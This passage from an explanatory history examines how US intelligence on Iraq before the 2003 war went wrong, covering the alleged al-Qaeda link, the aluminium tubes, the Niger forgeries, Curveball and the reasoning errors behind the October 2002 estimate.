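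American military planning was well advanced, with one option that used 250,000 troops after a slow build-up and a faster one that would begin with an Iraqi provocation. The planners had thought much less about what would follow. Another leaked British paper, quoted in HeraldNet's *Excerpts from the Downing Street memos*, warned that the American plans were "virtually silent" about an occupation, which could be long and costly.

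Straw told the meeting that the case for war was "thin". He said Iraq was not threatening its neighbours, and Libya, North Korea and Iran all had greater WMD capabilities. Judged by capability, Iraq was therefore not the most worrying potential source of weapons for terrorists. The attorney general added that a desire for regime change was not a legal basis for war, and that neither self-defence nor humanitarian need could justify one in this case. The remaining legal basis was the authority of the Security Council, whose resolutions were about weapons. Straw therefore proposed an ultimatum requiring Saddam to let the inspectors back in. Blair agreed that it would make a big difference, politically and legally, if Saddam refused.

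## The claimed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda

The fear that Saddam might arm terrorists would have had a stronger basis if he had already been working with al-Qaeda. American intelligence agencies looked hard for such a partnership in 2002 and did not find one. The CIA's head of analysis asked her staff what they could come up with if they stretched the evidence "to the maximum". Even then, in the paper they finished in June, they compared the ties between Saddam and bin Laden to those between rival intelligence services, each trying to exploit the other. In a July paper, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, found no compelling evidence of direct cooperation. Both papers appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which compares what the agencies believed before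 the war with what investigators learned after it.

### Rereading the raw reports

Some Pentagon officials thought the intelligence agencies were missing something. *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis of the Issue* (Levin, 2004) says that within weeks of the attacks, Feith had two consultants reading intelligence on terrorist groups and the states supporting them. Carl Levin was the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Feith's sternest critic there.

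In early 2002 a DIA analyst on loan to Feith's policy office found an old CIA report that bin Laden had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service. She asked the DIA to circulate the underlying material to the other agencies. A senior military intelligence analyst told her that this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz", and her request failed. This account comes from *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), in which the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy defended its own conduct. If the account is accurate, the agencies were not entirely open-minded either.

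In July Wolfowitz ordered a briefing for Rumsfeld on Iraq and al-Qaeda. His special assistant prepared it with the DIA analyst and another intelligence officer on loan to Feith. They were to read the reports without assuming that Saddam's secular officials and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. In a preparatory memo called "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", the analyst argued that intelligence judgments do not need the kind of proof a court demands, and that a decade of reports showed a pattern of Iraqi support.

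She was right about the standard of proof. But many weak reports make a strong case only if they come from separate people who were in a position to know. For example, reports of al-Qaeda members training at Salman Pak, an Iraqi base, surged after September 2001. The CIA traced them to three defectors, at least one of whom had exaggerated his access. Discovering this took source validation, which means checking who a source is, what he could know and whether others confirm it.

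A senior DIA analyst went through the memo's 26 points on 14 August and disagreed with more than half, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008), the record of a February 2007 hearing.

### One briefing, three audiences

Rumsfeld had already received the briefing on 8 August. One slide read, "Intelligence indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship." Another listed as a "known" contact a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers. The team also reported signs that Iraq and al-Qaeda were very good at keeping their relationship secret, which would explain the shortage of evidence for close ties.

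Rumsfeld sent the team to brief Tenet at the CIA on 15 August. The team removed a slide for this briefing headed "Fundamental Problems with How Intelligence Community is Assessing Information". The policy office later said the slide's critical tone might have distracted from the substance. Tenet called the presentation useful, but he later told investigators that he disagreed with it and had been trying to end the meeting politely.

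He then had the agencies' analysts meet Feith's staff on 20 August. Feith's staff complained that a draft CIA paper had too many caveats and left out the "key issue of Atta". The CIA made minor changes and, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes. The DIA analyst declined to write any, saying she was working for the policy office and "not wearing an intelligence hat".

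On 16 September the team gave the briefing at the White House to Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby. They had restored the slide criticising the agencies and added one about Prague, but they did not explain that the agencies disputed much of their evidence. Tenet learned of the meeting about two years later.

### Atta in Prague

The Prague story came from a single informant of the Czech intelligence service. In the autumn of 2001, the Czechs passed on his claim that Atta had met Ahmad al-Ani, the head of Iraqi intelligence in Prague, in April of that year. This was the closest thing anyone had to evidence that Iraq had helped with the attacks.

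The DIA described problems with the claim in July 2002. The informant had identified Atta only after the hijacker's face had been widely shown in the news, about five months after the supposed meeting. Atta had visited the country at other times, but no photograph or immigration record put him there in April 2001. The DIA thought the available information could neither prove nor disprove the meeting. By January 2003 the CIA was "increasingly skeptical" that it had happened.

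Cheney was still raising the possibility in June 2004, Levin notes, when many Americans wrongly believed that Saddam had been involved in the attacks. The FBI's evidence suggested that Atta was in the United States on 9 April, when the meeting supposedly took place. He checked out of a hotel in Virginia Beach on 4 April and rented a flat in Florida on 11 April, and his mobile phone was used to call Florida numbers around 9 April. Al-Ani told American interrogators that he had never heard of Atta before seeing him on the news. Someone else could have had the phone, and al-Ani had good reason to deny the meeting, but no evidence supported the informant's claim. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the meeting never occurred.

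In Cheney's defence, the Czech service stood by its informant until 2006. An official could fairly have called the meeting an unconfirmed report that American agencies doubted, but Feith's staff had no excuse for listing it as known.

### Al-Libi's story about weapons training

By early 2002 the Americans were holding Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom they took to be a senior al-Qaeda trainer. He said Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons, starting in December 2000.

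The DIA doubted him almost at once. On 22 February 2002 it pointed out that he could not say which Iraqis had helped, what materials they had used or where the training had taken place. It thought he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose by telling stories he knew would hold their interest. It also thought Saddam was unlikely to help a group he could not control.

Officials gradually dropped this warning as they repeated the claim. In July the DIA called the story "plausible", though still second-hand and short of detail, and in September it cleared a CIA paper that repeated it. In the January 2003 version, the CIA added that the two men had not returned from Iraq, so al-Libi could not know whether anyone had trained them, but it still called his account credible. In open testimony on 11 February 2003, five weeks before the invasion, Tenet told senators that Iraq had trained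 two al-Qaeda associates in "poisons and gases", without mentioning that the information was second-hand. Rice also said publicly that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in WMD.

Al-Libi withdrew the story in January 2004. He told the CIA that he had started making things up in American custody, after threats to hand him to another country, and had made up more once he was there. By his account, the foreign interrogators disliked his answers about Iraq and shut him in a box about 50 centimetres across for about 17 hours. After they had punched him for 15 minutes, he made up a story that three al-Qaeda members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons, and the interrogators gave him food. When they asked about biological weapons, he could not think of a lie because he did not know what the term meant.

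The foreign government denied pressuring him, and the CIA said it could not tell which of his statements were true. A prisoner's retraction is not much more reliable than his confession, but the DIA's original objections did not depend on the retraction, and investigators found nothing in Iraq or from other prisoners to support his first account.

### Zarqawi in Baghdad

The third claim began with the fact that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant whom the agencies regarded as an associate of al-Qaeda, was in Baghdad from May to November 2002. The CIA knew that a foreign service had given the Iraqis details to identify him, and it judged that Iraqi intelligence could almost certainly track his associates. It remained uncertain how far the Iraqi government was complicit.

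More militants linked to al-Qaeda were sheltering in north-eastern Iraq with Ansar al-Islam, a Kurdish Islamist group. American analysts suspected them of making poisons there, and after the invasion searchers found cyanide salts at one site. But Baghdad had not controlled this territory since 1991. The DIA warned in July 2002 that even proof that Iraq was helping Ansar would not necessarily mean that Iraq was supporting al-Qaeda.

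Powell nevertheless presented Zarqawi to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as a link between Iraq and terrorism. Documents captured after the invasion showed that Iraqi intelligence had set up a special committee to catch him but had not caught him. The CIA also learned from a prisoner that Zarqawi had turned down several attempts by bin Laden to recruit him. In 2005 it concluded that Saddam's government "did not have a relationship, harbor, or turn a blind eye toward" Zarqawi.

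One episode fits this conclusion less well. In early 2003 the Iraqis arrested a man suspected of involvement in the murder of an American diplomat in Jordan, a killing that investigators linked to Zarqawi. According to an Iraqi intelligence officer, Saddam ordered the man's release. Another former officer believed Saddam expected the man to fight the Americans when they came. If so, Saddam was prepared to use such people once an invasion was near, which falls short of a partnership with al-Qaeda. For their part, the agencies had wrongly assumed that a police state could find anyone it wanted.

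### What the investigators concluded

The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact, but that it had seen no evidence of a working operational relationship. The Senate committee's 2006 report confirmed only one meeting, in Sudan in 1995, when Saddam sent an intelligence officer, Faruq Hijazi, with orders to listen and promise nothing. Bin Laden asked for an office in Iraq, sea mines, military training and broadcasts of a radical Saudi preacher's speeches. Saddam refused everything except possibly the broadcasts. He also turned away an al-Qaeda envoy in 1998 and again in 2002.

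The CIA had therefore been right that bin Laden wanted to exploit Saddam, but wrong to think that Saddam was also trying to exploit bin Laden. Though cautious, the agency had still overstated how close the relationship was.

Much of this evidence came from prisoners, including Saddam, who had good reason to play down any dealings with al-Qaeda. One captured document described leaving "the door open" to cooperation after the 1995 meeting. By January 2006 the Americans had translated or summarised only 34 million of more than 120 million captured pages. But the committee thought the prisoners' statements largely matched the documents, and the officials in charge of the documents did not believe they had missed anything major.

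The agencies had been cautious before the war about whether Saddam would arm terrorists. In October 2002 a senior intelligence official told senators that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with WMD in the foreseeable future. The official thought the chance that he would use them if the United States attacked first was "pretty high". Tenet released this exchange on 7 October, the day Bush gave a major speech on Iraq in Cincinnati. Policymakers then wanted Tenet to say that the exchange did not conflict with what Bush had said, and he issued a statement saying so. In 2006 he told the committee that this had been "the wrong thing to do". Later the same day he wrote to explain that his only regret was having joined a public argument.

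In June 2008 the committee published a report comparing officials' speeches with the intelligence available at the time. According to Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee found that the intelligence contradicted officials in only one of its sixteen conclusions, which concerned their suggestions that Saddam was prepared to give WMD to terrorists for attacks on the United States. The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Some Republicans complained that the majority had refused to examine similar statements from the Clinton administration.

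### Criticism or intelligence?

In February 2007 the Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, reported that Feith's office had produced and circulated "alternative intelligence assessments" on Iraq and al-Qaeda. This was legal, and Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorised it, but Gimble called it "inappropriate" because the office had not made clear how far its assessments departed from the intelligence agencies' consensus. He did not rule on which side had been right.

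Feith called that finding "bizarre", according to Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-official defends claim on Iraq, Al Qaeda* quotes him as saying in an interview, "It's healthy to criticize the CIA's intelligence." His old office had defended its work at length in its comments on Gimble's draft, which The Washington Times (2007) attributes to Feith's successor, Eric Edelman. Edelman argued that the staff had offered a critique on Wolfowitz's orders and had not produced intelligence. He said their listeners already knew what the agencies thought, and that fewer officials would challenge the agencies' consensus if they had to set it out every time they disagreed with it.

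Some of this is persuasive. Policymakers ought to question intelligence, and in 2004 the Senate committee unanimously found that their questions had improved the CIA's work by sending analysts back to reports they had overlooked. Wolfowitz wrote after the first briefing that the aim was to "scrub one another's arguments". But the CIA did not know about the White House meeting, so it could not challenge the briefing there. The slides also went beyond a critique, because they asserted that cooperation existed rather than arguing only that the agencies had been too quick to rule it out. *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (Office of Senator Carl Levin, 2007) points out that the briefing's title began with the word "Assessing". Hadley and Libby very likely knew that the CIA was sceptical, but they are less likely to have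 known that the DIA had rejected more than half the points behind the briefing.

Edelman's best argument concerned Tenet. In the same October 2002 letter that released the reassuring testimony, Tenet told senators of "solid reporting" of senior contacts going back a decade and of "growing indications of a relationship with al-Qa'ida". Officials who wanted alarming material could therefore get some from the head of the CIA, which weakens Levin's claim that Feith's office was the only known source for what the administration said about the link. Levin cites Cheney's description of the office's analysis as the "best source of information", but Cheney said this in January 2004, long after the invasion. Gimble's investigators did not interview Hadley, so they had no account from him of what difference the briefing made.

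Levin described the affair as politicisation, the bending of intelligence judgments toward what policymakers want. Tenet's public statements do look like that, but most of the analysts kept to their judgments, and officials bypassed them. Anyone in the White House could have learned from the agencies' papers that Iraq and al-Qaeda probably were not partners. Reading the papers on Iraq's weapons would have made the same person more confident of something false, because the agencies themselves were wrong about the weapons.

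## How the October 2002 weapons estimate went wrong

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The report was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment in which any agency can record its dissent. After the invasion, a team of American-led investigators called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It concluded that Iraq had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 1991 and had got rid of its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time. It found no sign that Iraq had gone back to making any of these weapons.

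Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had happened. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traces the main judgments back to the raw intelligence. For most of them, someone in the government already had information that should have made the agencies less certain.

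### Three weeks in September

In May 2002 the White House asked the agencies for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and they began writing one without first preparing a classified estimate. Senator Richard Durbin of the intelligence committee got them to produce the estimate by writing to Tenet on 9 September, ten months after Bush had ordered work on a war plan. Three other senators sent similar letters within eight days. One of them, Dianne Feinstein, said Congress needed a formal assessment before it considered any resolution on Iraq.

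According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), four officials divided up the work on the estimate and took much of the language from existing papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September, met the agencies' analysts for a single day on 25 September, and had the estimate approved and printed on 1 October, although an estimate typically takes three to six months.

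To save time, the council that produced the estimate did not send the draft to outside experts. Its vice chairman thought this made no difference, because nobody disagreed and outsiders would have been "an amen chorus". But two government departments did disagree with parts of the draft, and an outside rocket engineer might well have agreed with them.

The commissioners concluded that the hurry did not substantially change the judgments, which is probably right, since most of the analysts had held these views for months. But the agencies lost some chances to catch mistakes because of the hurry. An interagency committee of nuclear specialists tried several times to meet about the most important piece of nuclear evidence but never did. The agencies could also have started earlier. In July the Senate committee's chairman had asked for an estimate covering Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional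 office did not pass his letter to the officials responsible for the subject.

The finished document ran to about 90 pages, nearly twice the usual length. Its main judgments were as follows.

| Subject | What most agencies judged | Stated certainty | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though hardly before 2007 | Moderate confidence | State Department: a limited effort at most. Energy Department: the programme had restarted, but the aluminium tubes were for rockets |
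| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories, and a bigger programme than before the 1991 war | High confidence | None |
| Chemical | Iraq had chemical agents, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of them, and was producing more | High confidence that it had agents | None |
| Drones | Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft to spread biological agents | "Probably" | Air Force: mainly for reconnaissance |

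The agencies also correctly judged that Iraq was deploying missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. The commissioners thought the agencies did better here because they could learn much about missiles from outside the country, whereas they could learn what a secretive government intended only from people or intercepted messages.

Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, calls the nuclear judgment perhaps the most worrying. It was also new, since in December 2000 the agencies had reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards restarting its nuclear programme. Until 2002 they had also said only that Iraq could have biological weapons, and had put its chemical stocks at 100 tonnes or less. In *Intelligence Failures* (2004), the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the change in these assessments suggested, but did not prove, political influence, which the inquiries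 later investigated. The agencies attributed the change to new evidence.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. They obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA decided that the tubes were probably rotors for gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, from the heavier ones. Each machine separates very little, so a weapons programme needs thousands.

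The Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in these rockets, and the tubes it now wanted had exactly the same dimensions as the rockets' tubes, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's measurements to other agencies in August 2001.

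The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The department thought they were too narrow and their walls too thick. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A centrifuge with carbon-fibre rotors, which Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war, could do four or five times as much work. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 machines. An army could easily use that many tubes for rockets, but no country that had secretly sought a bomb had ever run that many centrifuges.

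The CIA's best reply was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. The only centrifuges Iraq had made without much foreign help were old types with thick aluminium rotors. The Energy Department answered that nobody had ever got these old types to work beyond a pilot plant, and that the other design the CIA cited needed thinner walls.

The CIA also argued that Iraq's specifications were too exact, and the price too high, for an ordinary rocket. The price argument was wrong. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less exact one. But an analyst in 2002 could reasonably have found the specifications odd. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that the rockets had been scattering widely, and that engineers under pressure from a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to try to improve their accuracy.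 Even so, Iraq accepted rougher, home-made tubes for the rockets just before the war, which the investigators attributed to bureaucracy and fear.

The agencies did little to check the rocket explanation, and this is harder to excuse. The CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, an army unit with expertise in conventional weapons, which said it was "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. According to the commissioners' *Case Study*, the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, or that manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy in their rockets. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned him down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

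When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the army centre called this a cover story. At that point almost nothing could have changed their minds, because a confession would have confirmed the centrifuge theory and they treated a denial as deception, which they also counted as evidence for it.

Combining the agencies' views made things worse. The CIA and the DIA said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies thought this evidence was too weak without the tubes. The estimate therefore recorded a large majority for the view that the programme had restarted, although its members did not accept each other's reasons.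 Of the agencies that took part, only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the tubes and the conclusion. An Energy Department analyst later told the commissioners that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

The commissioners blamed the tubes error mainly on a failure to do basic technical analysis. This seems right, because analysts could have worked out what the tubes fitted without a spy in Iraq. After the war the Iraq Survey Group found no trace of a centrifuge designed around an 81-millimetre tube. It also found that Iraq already owned 500 tonnes of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited a centrifuge better.

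### The uranium papers from Niger

The evidence about African uranium came mostly from one foreign intelligence service. In late 2001 and early 2002, it sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore. One included what the service said was the exact text of the contract.

Cheney asked for more information. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who knew Niger, to talk to former officials there. Niger's former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract. He also recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, and said he had taken this to mean uranium but had let the subject drop. Wilson's trip therefore weakened the claim of a sale but gave a little support to the idea that Iraq might have wanted one.

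The October 2002 estimate said that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium from Africa. The key judgments at the front left this claim out, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. The agencies had been fairly careful up to this point.

On 9 October, a few days after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned the other agencies that the papers might not be genuine. CIA officers who received them through the State Department did not keep copies or send any to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts did not ask for them until months later. In January 2003 the analysts were still citing the African reports to the country's most senior general without mentioning the doubts. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked Bush to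 take the claim out of his State of the Union address, and on 28 January he made it, attributing it to the British government.

The IAEA recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it examined them. The signatures were false and the letterhead was wrong. The document describing the agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA agreed after examining the papers, and withdrew its three original reports in early April, after the invasion had begun. In June it told Tenet that without them it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found a record of only one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001. The Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had told him that Iraq did not deal in such material because of the sanctions.

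The CIA had six months to check a date against a calendar, which takes a minute. The papers had little effect on the estimate because they arrived too late and most agencies had not relied on the story. But the episode shows that an official could repeat a claim in good faith to the top of the government when nobody had taken responsibility for checking it.

### Curveball

The estimate's judgment about biological weapons depended heavily on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. He said that Iraq had built factories on trailers to hide the production of biological agents from inspectors, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one of these factories killed twelve people.

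German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, though the published text of *Case Study* does not name the country. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports from him. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he spoke no English and refused to talk to Americans. The service did not try to validate him as a source. It considered itself a "conduit" and thought the source was sound if analysts found the reports believable.

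This left out half the work of checking a source. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but only the officers who handle spies and informants can find out whether a man was where he says he was. Curveball was an engineer, and his story was technically possible. The estimate called him "credible," which apparently meant only that, but most readers would have assumed that somebody had checked him.

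There were warning signs well before the estimate:

- In May 2000 an American officer met Curveball once, for an inconclusive examination meant to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.
- In 2001 his German handlers described him as "out of control" and for a time could not find him.
- In 2001 two foreign services noticed satellite pictures showing a wall across the route that, by his account, the trailers took in and out of their base. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool them.
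- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

Three other people had each provided a single report of mobile factories, and the estimate attributed the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources". One of the three had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, Chalabi's exile group. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. By July analysts were using it again, because nothing on the report linked it to the notice. Another of the three took back his account after the war.

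In the autumn of 2002 the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany had lunch with a German intelligence representative and asked to see Curveball. By his account, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The German added that his service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of evidence besides Curveball's.

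His deputy for the region took it more seriously. At a meeting on 19 December she argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that his information had improved suspiciously over time. She said he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany, and that the supposed confirmation of his story showed only that he had been to certain places, not that anyone there made weapons. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the "master" of the case and sided with her. The next day the Germans again refused access but agreed that Washington could use the information publicly if it protected the source.

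On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's account, and urged great caution about using it on so important a subject. The division chief said he then told Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before Powell spoke to the Security Council. McLaughlin and Tenet said they remembered no such warnings. Two of the division chief's colleagues recalled hearing at the time about his conversation with McLaughlin. The commissioners were confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but thought the warnings had become milder as people passed them up the agency and wrote them down. They found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts, although his speech relied on Curveball.

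After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. He was not in Iraq when the accident supposedly happened. Two trailers that American troops had found turned out to be for making hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May and thought he had probably lied to get permanent asylum. One analyst had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. He told the commissioners that his office director had accused him of "making waves" and that he later had to leave the weapons centre.

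### How much four reports are worth

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether several reports come from different people. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a country has a secret weapons programme. A report then arrives that is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. By Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the analyst multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent.

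If three more reports of the same strength arrive from people who know nothing of one another, the analyst multiplies by three each time:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds are 81 to 1, or about 99 percent.

But if the later reports only repeat the first source, they add nothing and the probability stays at 75 percent. An analyst who mistakes repetition for independent confirmation thinks the chance of being wrong is about one in 80, when it is one in four. If the source was a fabricator whose reports would have appeared whether or not the programme existed, the first report should not have raised the probability either, and it returns to 50 percent.

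The numbers are invented, but the danger was real because analysts at the time usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or several. Curveball's hundred reports made up nearly everything the agencies had on mobile factories. Several other countries also received his information, so when their services agreed with the Americans, both were relying partly on the same source. The commissioners thought such sharing helped explain why Western services were nearly unanimous.

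The starting odds matter as well. An analyst who already thought it 90 percent likely that Iraq had the weapons would reach 96 percent after one report of this strength. To that analyst, the difference between one source and four would hardly seem worth investigating. This may be why the warnings about Curveball had so little effect on people who were already convinced.

### Tanker trucks and satellite pictures

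In the estimate, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stocks. They still gave a range of 100 to 500 tonnes and said Iraq had added much of this in the previous year.

The lower figure came from gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and used before 1991. Inspectors had never been able to confirm Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed the missing material. For the upper figure, the analysts considered how much Iraq had held before the 1991 war and how much its forces could deliver. Both figures were estimates of what Iraq might have had, and nobody had seen any of it.

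The claim about new production came mainly from satellite pictures. From March 2002, analysts noticed a distinctive type of tanker truck at about eleven sites, including ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts took them as a sign of chemical weapons. Because there were so many shipments, they inferred that the army already had the weapons in its supply system, and therefore that Iraq must have made more within the past year.

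Each step depended on the one before, but the analysts did not carry the uncertainty forward. If someone is 80 percent sure of each of three steps, the conclusion is only about 51 percent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Senate Intelligence Committee called this "layering". Readers could not tell from the estimate that so much depended on what was in the trucks. The trucks could equally have been there to supply water or put out fires. After the war, the government's own imagery analysts concluded that the activity at one of the two most suspicious sites was routine maintenance and supply.

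Another problem was that the apparent increase in activity may only have reflected greater satellite coverage. American satellites had previously concentrated on Iraqi forces near the no-fly zones. Between 2001 and 2002 the number of pictures taken for weapons intelligence more than doubled, and in March 2002 the satellites began covering many more suspected sites. Analysts began to see more trucks that same month. Some of the depots had never had regular coverage before, so nobody knew how many trucks were normal there.

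The analysts apparently did not know how much the satellite coverage had changed. The people who directed the satellites knew but had not explained it adequately. An analyst could have discovered the problem without any new intelligence from Iraq by asking how often each depot had been photographed the year before.

Human sources provided some support, most of it poor. One defector said that Iraq had made a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts knew this was absurd, but they ignored it and used his claim that Iraq had learned to keep the nerve agent VX stable in storage. Another source described a factory that made castor oil for sarin, also a nerve agent. Castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin, so the analysts decided that he must have meant a factory that could make both. They made the corrections that suited what they already believed, although correcting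 a source is sometimes sensible, because a truthful driver or guard may get the chemistry wrong.

Curveball's reports were about biological weapons, but they also influenced the judgment on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commissioners that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme. The reports of mobile biological factories changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The estimate therefore presented both judgments with high confidence, even though much of the confidence in the chemical judgment came from the biological one.

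### The drones and the map of America

Iraq was building small unmanned aircraft, but the agencies disagreed about what they were for. Before the 1991 war, Iraq had tried to convert a MiG-21 fighter into a drone that would spray biological agents. It later worked on a pilotless version of a training jet, which analysts thought had the same purpose. When that project ran into trouble, they inferred that the new small drones were meant to replace it in that role, though only one human source said so directly.

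The Air Force, which knew most about aircraft, dissented from the estimate's view of Iraq's drones. It pointed out that they were small and better suited to reconnaissance, though they could in principle carry a biological agent. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the Air Force about one of the two models and concluded that the other was for electronic warfare. An Iraqi officer explained that the army wanted drones for reconnaissance because it had lost many generals on helicopter reconnaissance flights during the war with Iran.

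The more frightening claim was that Iraq might use the drones against the United States. They could fly a little over 500 kilometres, so Iraq would have had to bring them close to the American coast first. The only evidence of such a plan was that an Iraqi purchasing agent abroad had tried to buy autopilots for the drones, and his order included mapping software that covered the fifty American states. The agencies reasoned that such maps were useless anywhere else, so the order "strongly" suggested an interest in American targets.

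The agent said he had ordered the maps by mistake, thinking the autopilot might not work without them. While the estimate was being finished, a CIA analyst interviewed him and at first decided he was lying, since the seller's website did not offer the maps on the same page as the autopilots. The analyst then found that in early 2001, when the agent used the page, it had offered the maps as he described.

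Several CIA analysts asked for softer wording while the agencies' leaders were meeting to approve the estimate. Their concern reached Tenet only after the meeting, and he kept the word "strongly" because the agencies had finished their review and nobody had yet confirmed the new information. The short deadline probably did affect the text here. Six days later Bush said in Cincinnati that Iraq was looking into ways to use the drones against the United States. In early March 2003 the CIA told the chairman of the House intelligence committee that the purchase might have been a mistake.

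### What the analysts assumed

All these errors made Iraq look more dangerous, which would be odd if they had been accidents. The analysts started from the belief that Saddam was hiding weapons and would build more once the inspectors had gone. This was reasonable, because he had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors for years and obstructed them until they left. In 1991 the agencies had discovered that he was far closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought, and they did not want to underestimate him again. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticism of their failure to detect the September 2001 plot probably reinforced this worry.

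The belief that Iraq had banned weapons became too firm to test. CIA nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several Iraqi sources said before the war that the weapons no longer existed, but officers tended to assume that these sources were lying or did not know. Headquarters told its collectors to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq had, but never asked them to check whether it had any.

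The analysts also used Iraqi secrecy to explain the lack of evidence. They wrote in the estimate that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons work because Iraq was so good at concealment. Iraq did hide things, so a failed search proved little, but it was not evidence that the weapons existed. Suppose Iraq could hide any weapons well enough to defeat nine searches in ten. An honest search would then find nothing 90% of the time if Iraq had weapons, and every time if it had none, so an empty search should slightly lower the probability that Iraq had them. Even if Iraqi concealment had been perfect, an empty search should have left that probability unchanged.

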